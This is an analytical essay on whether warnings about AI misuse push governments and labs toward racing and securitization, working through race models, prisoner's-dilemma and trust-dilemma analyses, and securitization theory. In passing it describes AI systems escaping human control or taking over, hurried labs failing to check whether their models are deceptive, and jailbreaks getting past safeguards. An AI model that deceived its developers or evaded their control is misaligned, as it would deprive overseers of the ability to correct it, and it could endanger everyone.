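# The fear that warnings about AI misuse fuel racing and securitization

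## What the fear is and who holds it

Many warnings about artificial intelligence concern who might get hold of it, such as terrorists, dictators, reckless companies or hostile states. Some of those who worry most about AI think such warnings can backfire. They argue that if a government or company hears that one of these actors may soon have powerful AI, it will decide to build it first. The work would then go faster and with less care, perhaps in secret and under military direction, making it less likely that anyone controls the resulting AI. People who believe this have a reason to say little about such actors, however dangerous they consider them.

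A small example comes from the prehistory of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely no, and in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that came out largely through the later court case between the two men. By the end of 2015 they had helped to found OpenAI. The assumption that somebody would build AI anyway, together with an unwelcome actor who might do it first, was enough to make a case for starting, even though nothing in the email is belligerent.

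### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to AI as an extinction threat, defines AGI slightly more strictly, as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to getting along at a party. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. MIRI doubts that AI would stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. The birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the human brain, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

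Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. An alignment pessimist, as the term is used here, is someone who thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. The *Full Transcript* of his 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless includes a short explanation of the view. He says nobody knows how to put chosen goals into an AI. Training gets it to behave in a certain way in the situations it trained on, but he expects it to do strange things outside them. He compares this to natural selection, which optimised humans only for spreading their genes but produced creatures who enjoy sex and invented condoms. In his view, a superintelligence with goals as accidental as that would use the atoms in people's bodies for something else.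 He is confident that it would win, though he can't say how, just as he can't predict the next move of a chess program that is much better than he is.

Misuse is harm from AI that does what its user wants when the user wants something harmful. Progress against misalignment, where AI doesn't do what its user wants, can therefore increase the danger of misuse, since a tyrant gets more out of an obedient AI than an unruly one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) centers on this trade-off and finds that almost nobody has appreciated it.

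Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which presented research he did at OpenAI. He argued that once AIs act as agents, misusing one means telling it to go off and do something on its own, and from then on the episode looks much like an AI that went bad by itself. He would rather speak of a "misaligned coalition", meaning any group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge. That seems sensible for monitoring and security, because the same tools serve both cases. It helps less with the fear about warnings, which depends on what listeners do when they hear that the danger is a person, and in particular somebody else.

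### Two kinds of misuse

The word covers two threats that have little in common apart from a human with bad intentions. In one of them, people who are now weak gain the means to do enormous harm. The stock case is a terrorist whose chatbot helps to design a pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a serious attempt at biological weapons and failed, and the worry is that a similar group with a good enough AI would not fail. (It is a worry only where attack gains more from AI than defence does. If the same AI helps everyone else to detect and treat the disease just as much, the terrorist is not much better off.)

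The other threat is power concentration, in which an already powerful person, company or state uses AI to gain control over everyone else. A president might use AI to overthrow the constitution, or the head of an AI company might use it to overthrow the president. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a list of ways AI could turn out badly, includes a domestic version, in which bad actors turn democracies authoritarian, and a foreign one, in which authoritarian countries come to exert significant power over the United States and other democracies.

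Ngo's example of bioweapons shows that the case for releasing AI systems openly depends on which threat one has in mind. Open release looks reckless if the worry is terrorists. But military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and states will have AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, so someone worried about states might want more open release to help the defenders.

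The two threats also differ in what they imply about speed. Developers can guard against terrorists by training models to refuse dangerous requests, removing dangerous knowledge from the training data and controlling who gets access. None of this requires staying ahead of terrorists, who are not building frontier models. Somebody could still argue for developing defensive technology faster, but most of the remedies are restrictions, which alignment pessimists tend to like. Pessimists can therefore warn about terrorists and still recommend much the same policies as before. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the spread of powerful AI to terrorists and rogue states among the factors that make catastrophe more likely, partly because of misuse itself and partly because each additional actor capable of frontier development makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange.

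Power concentration is a harder case. A model's refusals offer little protection against whoever owns the model, although a chief executive plotting a coup might first have to obtain a version without the safeguards, and colleagues could notice. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections might also restrain a domestic plotter, but they don't bind a foreign government. If a rival state can build the technology itself, the remaining options are to agree that neither side will build it, to use force, or to build it first. Building it first requires neither the rival's consent nor a war, and many people stand to make money from it.

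The worry about racing (developing AI faster, and with less care, to get ahead of a rival) applies mainly to warnings that a foreign state could use AI to concentrate power. A warning that one's own president might use AI to end elections is hardly an argument for giving the president a secret AI programme.

But fear of the foreign version can make the domestic one more likely. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional scenario in which an American company automates AI research in 2029, with Chinese competitors months behind. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, consolidates all American AI development under a classified council. Whenever somebody proposes to rein in the company that runs the council's systems, the answer is that China would pull ahead. By 2035 the company's executives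 are steering every major decision. The scenario is not evidence, but it follows the order of events that people who fear the rhetoric have in mind.

### From a warning to a distorted ranking

Spelled out, the fear is a chain of six steps:

1. Somebody names a bad actor who might get powerful AI.
2. Listeners conclude that a good actor, usually themselves, has to get it first.
3. The state comes to treat AI as a matter of national survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, a process that scholars of international relations call securitization.
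4. Money, secrecy and rivalry speed up work on making AI more capable.
5. Alignment pessimists see this coming and play misuse down.
6. Their stated risk rankings, meaning the order of importance they publicly give to misalignment, misuse and other sources of catastrophe, stop being a good guide to what they believe.

The chain starts with a prediction about governments and companies and ends with one about the pessimists themselves. Either prediction could be true without the other. The race could be real even if no pessimist had toned down a warning, and pessimists could be keeping quiet for fear of a race that their warnings would never have caused.

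Some speakers call for a race outright. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". A code on the page led to a letter about China's surging AI capabilities, with a five-point plan for winning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as one example of a story that AI companies had promoted for years and benefited from. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, which predicted and urged a government AGI project, made the argument in the most detail. People who fear AI also use this reasoning. An essay in *Time* describes the worry that if "we" don't sprint, someone less responsible will, where "we" sometimes means the West and sometimes a single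 laboratory.

Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that China also hears American talk of dominance through AI. If Chinese leaders accepted that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, it would make sense for them to try to catch up, or else to try to get AI development stopped altogether so that nobody would have that power.

People can feel they are in a race without thinking their opponent is wicked. A laboratory convinced that its competitors are decent but careless also has a motive to get ahead of them, and it may have picked up that conviction from warnings about *misalignment*. In a discussion under the post *We're all in this together*, Thane Ruthenis, a commenter who wants an international ban on AGI, explained how dangerous the technology is. Another commenter suggested that, to a policymaker, a superintelligence that invents nanotechnology in days and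 topples governments in hours sounds like "a weapon you had better get immediately". Ruthenis agreed that this was a difficult framing problem. If so, keeping quiet about bad actors removes only part of the motive to race, because the pessimists' main message also contributes to it.

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, disputes that having a rival is reason enough to race. She argues that going fast is not clearly good for the racers, even if they are selfish. She admits that this is hard to get across to people who say they are racing and visibly are.

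### Three claims that sound alike

A pessimist who dismisses a question about misuse could mean that misuse is unlikely, that it matters less than misalignment, or that talking about it does harm. These claims are easy to confuse because each can be expressed as "let's not dwell on that". The first two are about AI and the people who will have it, and can be argued with evidence on those subjects. The third is about strategy. It depends on how audiences respond, and it can be true even if misuse is both likely and terrible.

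People do hold the claims separately. Hadshar thinks AI-enabled power concentration is among the world's most pressing problems, but also that drawing attention to it might trigger it. Ruthenis regards misuse of an aligned AGI as close to the default because, he writes, the utopias of most governments and companies would be death or a hellscape for most other people. He immediately adds that "we need to outrace everyone else" is the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky's view is that if nobody can aim a superintelligence, nobody can misuse one either, so who holds it hardly matters. This view applies only to superintelligence, and weaker systems could still be misused.

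Still, the claims depend on each other. The more likely someone thinks it is that a hurried superintelligence would kill everyone, the more harm they will see in saying anything that hurries people. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will find the same speech fairly harmless, or even useful. Opinion on this varies widely. An informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, which Holden Karnofsky cites in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, included respondents who put the chance of alignment problems drastically worsening the future below 5% and others who put it above 95%. Even an optimist about alignment may dislike a race, though. *Misalignment or misuse?* holds that race dynamics raise the chances of all kinds of risk, including misuse.

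### Who says it, and who is said to think it

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, stated the worry early and plainly in that same post, from 2021. He contrasted a "caution" frame, in which the main danger is building transformative AI too hastily, with a "competition" frame, in which what matters is who builds it first. He feared that people would overrate the competition frame by default. He argued that they get more excited about "helping the good guys beat the bad guys" than about avoiding a bad outcome nobody intends, and that they are too sure who the good guys are. Competing is also more lucrative, he thought, and misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. He worried that people would therefore downplay misalignment and rush out unsafe systems. But he gave both frames serious weight and did not recommend silence about either.

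The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", describes the question of whom an aligned AI would be aligned *with* as a "potentially divisive and race-spurring frame". He still spends most of the essay on the question because he thinks it matters.

Hadshar comes closest to giving advice about how to discuss the risk. She writes that work against power concentration could give power-seekers ideas (an attention hazard, where pointing to a harmful possibility leads someone to pursue it). It could also "trigger a scramble for power" if everyone comes to think that everyone else is scrambling. She suggests using less adversarial language, with "power concentration" in place of "power grabs", and thinks that for now most people should keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. She says all this openly in an article meant to get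 the risk taken seriously.

None of these three argues from near-certain doom. The fear is supposed to explain the silence of the alignment pessimists themselves, but much of the evidence for what they think is second-hand. Carlsmith reports that "Yudkowskians", asked whom the AI would be aligned with, answer in frustration that people are fighting over a poisoned banana. Even taken at face value, they are claiming that AI would be deadly to whoever wins it. Carlsmith added the remark about spurring races.

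Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, comes closer to strategic writing. He calls for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If it begins in the United States, he wants China to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage, so he was plainly thinking about how a rival would read the message. But he also calls AI a technology that "can have no true owner", and someone who believes that would write the same way without any strategy.

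## How fear of a bad actor becomes a reason to build faster

In an April 2023 forum post, *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, Simeon Campos (simeon_c) argued that if a developer able to build AGI worries mostly about misuse and thinks it is morally the best of its peers, it should, by its own reasoning, race to build AGI first. Campos himself is more afraid of accidents, by which he means misaligned AI. He wrote the post quickly after talking with someone who hadn't seen the connection between fear of misuse and racing.

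### The case for racing quietly

The argument begins with power concentration, the idea that whoever controls AGI would have unprecedented control over everyone else. If that person has bad intentions, it is probably the end for everybody else. A lab head who distrusts the ethics of another lab's head will therefore want to build AGI first. So will a government that distrusts another, and Campos gives the example of the United States fearing China.

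He then considers weaker actors, since early AGIs might let a great many people make bioweapons or launch massive cyberattacks. There could be a period in which everyone is able to kill everyone else and nobody yet has a "defensive AGI", one powerful enough to prevent attacks through deterrence and surveillance. A laboratory that considers itself responsible will want to build the defensive AGI in time to avoid that period. Fear of terrorists, which is mostly a reason for restrictions, can therefore also become a reason to build faster.

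Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) are also hard to prevent, so every public release creates an opportunity for misuse. The developer Campos describes should therefore race as fast as possible internally and release only enough to raise the capital it needs to reach AGI. He stresses that a developer could choose this strategy because of certain beliefs about the world, without any secretly evil intentions.

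Racing is about the worst result for anyone worried about misalignment, because a hurried laboratory patches problems with the quickest fix that works, has no time to study how its models work internally, and does too little to check whether they are deceptive. It may not notice that its priorities are wrong, because preventing misuse takes much less engineering than preventing misalignment. Restricting access keeps a dangerous model away from bad actors, but it doesn't stop the model itself from misbehaving.

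Campos adds, however, that apart from speed, most measures that help against misuse also help against accidents. These include audits, licensing, keeping models closed, controlling computing power, and making models harder to jailbreak. On his account, someone who warns about misuse and asks for licensing does the pessimists no harm. The harm comes when a listener who is able to build AGI also concludes that they should build it faster.

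That conclusion also depends on the premise about being the most ethical of one's peers, which is easy to accept because few developers or governments believe that their rivals would be better custodians. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a 2026 paper on competition with China that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". The paper advises, among other things, that we stop making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, which differs from building faster but follows from the same fear.

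### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put much of this reasoning into a mathematical model ten years before Campos. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s.

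A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The maximum µ measures how much skill counts relative to risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

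Suppose that nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because its own success at safety s is worth s and a rival's is worth s(1 − e). On the other side, it would have won one time in n anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance at

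s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Enmity and the number of teams enter only as a product, so doubling the enmity between two teams is as dangerous as adding two more teams.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. The least capable teams therefore take the most risk.

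If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The runner-up could draw level by accepting a safety level lower than the leader's level s by Δ. It would then get s − Δ from winning and s(1 − e) from losing, where e is its enmity toward the leader, so it is tempted whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to choose s = Δ/e (or full safety if Δ is larger than e). A leader with a close pursuer must therefore cut corners, and must cut more of them the more the pursuer dreads the leader's victory. If an American tells the world that AI will bring permanent dominance, and the Chinese believe it, that reduces the safety margin of a leading American team.

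Putting µ = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity between teams never increases the risk. Adding teams usually does, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, with µ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

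Armstrong and colleagues reach the surprising result that ignorance is always safest, which they call a curse of too much information. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) softens this result. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and compete harder. The paper concludes that public information is less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Unfortunately, people who worry about a race to superintelligence expect it to be highly decisive.

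The effect of hostility may also be less gradual than the formulas suggest. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a lagging state waits if it is only moderately hostile or far behind, but cuts corners if it is very hostile and close to the leader.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team that is careful enough can make its AI completely safe, and that somebody always builds AI. Both assumptions will bother an alignment pessimist.

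### An example with numbers

A simplified version shows how enmity can tip the decision. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose a developer expects the same level of safety whoever wins. Then

value = chance of safety × (1 − enmity × chance the rival wins).

Suppose that if the developer is careful, the chance of safety is 0.8 and the rival's chance of winning is 0.7. If the developer races, the chance of safety falls to 0.5 and the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.4. Being careful is then worth 0.8 − 0.56e and racing is worth 0.5 − 0.2e, where e is the developer's enmity toward the rival. The two are equal when 0.3 = 0.36e, so racing is better once enmity passes about 0.83.

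At enmity 0.5, care scores higher than racing, 0.52 to 0.40, but at enmity 1 racing scores higher, 0.30 to 0.24. In the second case, the developer accepts a rise in the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 50% to cut the chance of a future under the rival's AI from 56% to 20%. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it prefers racing, which lowers their combined chance from 76% to 70%.

An enmity of 0.83 is extreme, because a safe victory by the rival has lost five-sixths of its value. But the tipping point depends on how much safety the developer thinks it gives up by racing. If racing lowered safety only to 0.7, enmity of about 0.36 would be enough. Developers who believe they can hurry without being reckless can therefore have reason to race even if they don't think very badly of their rivals.

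### Why pessimism alone does not stop racing

Racing can be the better choice even for a developer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Suppose the chance of safety is 0.02 whether the developer races or not, and the rival's chances of winning are as before. Being careful is then worth 0.02 × (1 − 0.7e) and racing 0.02 × (1 − 0.4e), where e is enmity. Racing is better at any enmity above zero, and twice as good at enmity 1. There is hardly any safety left to lose, and racing makes the developer's own side more likely to win if AI does turn out to be safe.

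The choice depends on the proportion of the remaining chance that racing removes. Dividing the original 0.8 and 0.5 by ten leaves the tipping point at 0.83. So "we will probably all die" is not an argument against racing here, but "racing makes it several times likelier that we die" may be. Adam Kaufman made a related point about real people in a comment on the post *Winning the power to lose*, saying that some accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, do not think the risk is close to zero. They can understand the situation fully and still choose differently.

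The answer changes if there is a third option, in which nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose the developer values that outcome at 0.4. For the pessimist, this is at least twenty times better than racing or building carefully. An optimist with enmity 0.5 would turn it down, since careful building is worth 0.52. Pessimism therefore matters very little until not building is a real possibility, when it matters a great deal. But no developer can choose this option alone, because a pessimist who stops while the others continue only raises the rival's chance of winning.

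*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes conditions in which danger restrains developers without an agreement. In its model, two firms that care only about profit continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The further the leading AI outruns safety, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing themselves, and when it is high, only pacing is stable. Unlike in the hopeless case above, a pause does some good here because it gives safety research time to catch up.

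Their result also bears on the advice to race internally and deploy little. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, restraint becomes harder to sustain, since a cheat can build a larger lead before the other firm responds. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that ignorance is safest, but its teams choose their safety level once and can't react to anything, so they can use knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can respond to each other need to see what their rivals are doing. Campos's well-meaning developer therefore makes it harder for everyone else to hold back when it keeps its best models to itself.

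### What winning is worth

Under Campos's post, commenter Greg Colbourn proposed telling people that the race is suicidal because everyone dies no matter who wins. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, replied that he doubted this would work. He thinks much of the risk is in worlds where the chance of catastrophe looked closer to 50% than 100% beforehand. One developer's speed changes that chance by much less, since somebody else might cause the same catastrophe anyway. Reasonable people may also put the chance at 10% where he puts it at 50%. They could conclude that racing adds 0.03 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe for every percentage point it adds to their share of the future.

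On those figures, racing is worthwhile unless catastrophe is more than about 33 times as bad as losing the whole future to a rival. Many people would consider catastrophe that much worse, but a developer who dreads the rival may not. Christiano concluded that if the risk of takeover is 10%, winning has a real and potentially huge benefit, but nobody should be allowed to take that risk unilaterally. He would rather tell policymakers and the public that a risk above 10% is obviously unacceptable, "because that's an argument we can actually win". He thought even 1% would probably be enough for that audience.

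Colbourn was unpersuaded. He put the risk at at least 50% and pointed out that Christiano had spoken of even odds of doom on a podcast. That is a fair complaint about candour towards chief executives, but it does not refute the reply. As the worked example shows, a developer who expects even odds of doom can still want to be the one who takes the gamble. People outside the race have less reason to accept it because they get none of the winner's prize.

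Winning the race may bring less benefit than it seems to. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the case in which AI rapidly builds better AI and leaves one competitor far ahead. The same process would make it more likely that no human ends up in control. They therefore discount the benefits of racing, even against an opponent who isn't racing.

### Whether the rival has to be bad

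Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* warns about well-meaning people who become convinced they are racing an unsafe and misuse-prone opponent, as American scientists and strategists mistakenly did twice in the 1940s and 1950s. A commenter objected that the opponent needn't be misuse-prone, arguing that believing there is any opponent is enough because most of the danger comes from accidents.

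A developer can have a reason to race even if it fears only that its rival is careless. In *Racing to the Precipice*, zero enmity leads to full safety, but the model gives every team the same attitude to risk. Two laboratories that were equally careful, and equally happy to see each other win, would have no reason to hurry. But suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has no enmity and expects its rival's AI to be safe with probability 0.3. If the developer is careful, its own AI is safe with probability 0.8, but the rival wins 70% of the time, so the overall chance of safety is 0.45. If it races, its own AI is safe with probability 0.6, but the rival wins only 40% of the time, so the overall chance is 0.48. The developer therefore expects racing to be safer, although nobody wants to misuse anything. If the rival reasons in the same way, both will cut their safety.

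### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Defenders of racing often say that holding back is not an option because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the superpowers instead face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would, and builds only if it isn't.

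One argument against racing to build superintelligence starts from the same assumptions as the case for it: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and chiefly concerned with survival. On these assumptions, a rival that believes in this advantage has good reason to attack the project before it finishes. Losing control of an AI able to defeat every army would also be terrible. If its owners did keep control, a handful of people would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

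To illustrate the game, Katzke and Futerman give each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from building. It should therefore hold back if q exceeds one-ninth, or about 11%. This sort of reasoning supports their claim that verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

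In a less comforting example from the same paper, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it counts as equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control, so it builds. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would not run the 10% risk if it were certain that China would refrain. But it would have to be more than 90% certain before it abstained, compared with only 11% under the payoffs above. Knowing that a situation is a trust dilemma is therefore little help in judging how good the inspections have to be.

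The case for racing also depends partly on counting Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same simplification in its model, but notes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. In the American example, treating conquest as less bad than extinction favours restraint if it is less than half as bad. It can also make racing more tempting, particularly when extinction is unlikely, because a state that races and loses then loses less.

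*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a condition for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, one of two countries is certain to get AGI first. That country receives A and the other receives B, and if either has accelerated, both lose c because of the added danger. Let x be the chance that a country developing at the normal pace still beats an accelerating rival. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

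Warnings about misuse can push this condition in either direction. The cost c includes the danger that AGI will help someone make weapons of mass destruction, so a government that hears a warning about terrorists has more reason to hold back. (Campos's defensive AGI is the exception, because its builder thinks going faster reduces the danger.) If the warning is that the rival would use AGI to dominate, the value of coming second (B) falls and acceleration becomes more attractive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

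*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026, appears to contradict this, because it finds that the fear of losing never produces a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a lone builder either wins a prize W or, with probability q, causes doom, a loss of size D. Mutual restraint is stable if q is greater than W/(W + D), a threshold that doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable when the chance of doom is above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1%.

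The two models define holding back differently. In the August post, it means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody can lose. For Abraham and colleagues, it only means going slower, so somebody still gets AGI and the fear of coming second remains. The result of the worked example depended on the same option.

Even with that option, a frightening rival makes restraint more fragile. Suppose, in the August model, that the chance of doom is 20%, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each side has even odds of winning if both build. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71% sure. A commenter on the post raised the further difficulty that, for an individual leader, building quickly could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or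 less forever, which would make the prize very large.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under their formulas, two evenly matched states in a nearly deterministic, winner-takes-all contest can sustain mutual restraint once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival races. If 30% less is at stake in who wins, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also find a case that models with identical players miss, in which the front-runner would rather pause but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

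Katzke and Futerman are right about states that consider superintelligence dangerous enough and believe an agreement would stop everyone. Actual governments may not meet those conditions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models states as valuing their own capability minus some multiple of their rival's. The model leaves out catastrophe, so a prisoner's dilemma follows almost automatically. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a prospective one. That is unconvincing as an account of what a survival-minded state ought to want, though it may be closer to what worries officials from day to day.

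In a trust dilemma, each side's choice also depends heavily on what it believes the other is doing. A government that believes its rival will never stop has a reason to build even if it thinks superintelligence is extremely dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans already talk as if it were. If that judgment is right, such talk is helping to start a race.

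## How a threat becomes a matter of national security

Governments do little about most of the warnings they receive. A warning about a rival's AI leads to a secret programme with emergency money only if officials accept that the country's survival is at stake and that ordinary procedures won't protect it. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the main text of securitization theory and describes how people come to accept such claims.

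### From a warning to an emergency

The theory grew out of a dispute in the 1990s about what "security" should mean. The word had traditionally referred to the military defence of the state, but a new generation of scholars wanted it to include poverty, human rights and the environment as well. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts that Buzan, Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute worried that calling a problem a matter of security, even for a good cause, might invite the state to handle it outside the usual legal and political limits. Alignment pessimists who dislike talk of bad actors have much the same worry.

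In the Copenhagen account, securitization starts when a speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected. This is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or a local species, if people accept that it has a legitimate claim to survive. The speaker proposes extraordinary measures to save it, such as secrecy, special powers or war. An audience then accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", and the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people can bargain over the proposal and vote it down.

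Suppose a defence minister tells the cabinet that a rival's AI will be able to disarm the country within two years, and asks for a classified programme exempt from normal budget rules. If the cabinet agrees, it has securitized AI. On the same evidence, it could instead ask the finance ministry for an estimate and put the matter on next month's agenda, in which case it would not have securitized AI.

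The Copenhagen School borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that people can do things by speaking, as when someone gets married by saying "I do" at a wedding. In the same way, a minister who persuades people that something is an existential threat turns it into a security issue, whether or not it is dangerous. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have suspended civil rights and fought wars over terrorism, not traffic accidents. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that a successful securitization doesn't prove that the state was in danger, only that somebody was convincing.

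Securitization requires a speaker with authority and a willing audience, which limits what an ordinary warning can do. The speakers who succeed are usually ministers, generals or other members of an elite. A worried researcher writing on a forum can't securitize an issue, although an official might use the researcher's argument.

Not all talk of danger takes this form either. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish language about threats, which involves an adversary and a call for urgent action, from language about risks, in which the speaker points to conditions that could lead to harm and recommends precautions. They find both in American government texts on AI. Warnings about terrorists using chatbots involve an adversary, but most of the remedies people propose are ordinary precautions.

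Some critics of the Copenhagen School think the climate crisis is so dire that governments *should* securitize it, because nothing else will raise the necessary resources. Pessimists who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence are in a similar position. Since a ban would be an emergency measure, they can hardly object to such measures in general, but they do object to which threat governments treat as the emergency.

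### Whose survival is at stake

The Copenhagen School concentrated on states and similar groups because these easily cast one another as threats. A speaker who wants to protect the whole world has more trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver addressed this problem in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) by developing the idea of macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, though not necessarily as large as humanity. In the Cold War, for example, each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and many countries came to frame their own narrower fears in terms of that claim.

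The response a warning encourages depends on whether the danger comes from people or from a machine. A hostile government threatens some people and not others, so a speaker who warns about it divides the world into those who need protection and those they need protection from. The obvious way to protect the first group is to make it stronger than the second, which means building AI if strength comes from AI. But if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, the hostile government's own citizens need protection too. Building it first protects nobody, and the rival's cooperation becomes necessary.

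A warning that names a human enemy can still give rival states a reason to work together. A terrorist who releases a contagious disease, for example, endangers China as much as the United States. Naming the technology as the threat, meanwhile, does little to encourage cooperation if listeners assume that only other people's AI will get out of control. A speaker may also sincerely want to save the world by making one country strong. Gideon Futerman, co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, reads Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays this way.

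National and global survival can also coincide. Writing about nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that a policy that ignores humanity's survival will eventually fail to protect the nation as well. He thinks talk of national security tends to hide this because the great powers' strategic cultures readily justify deterrence.

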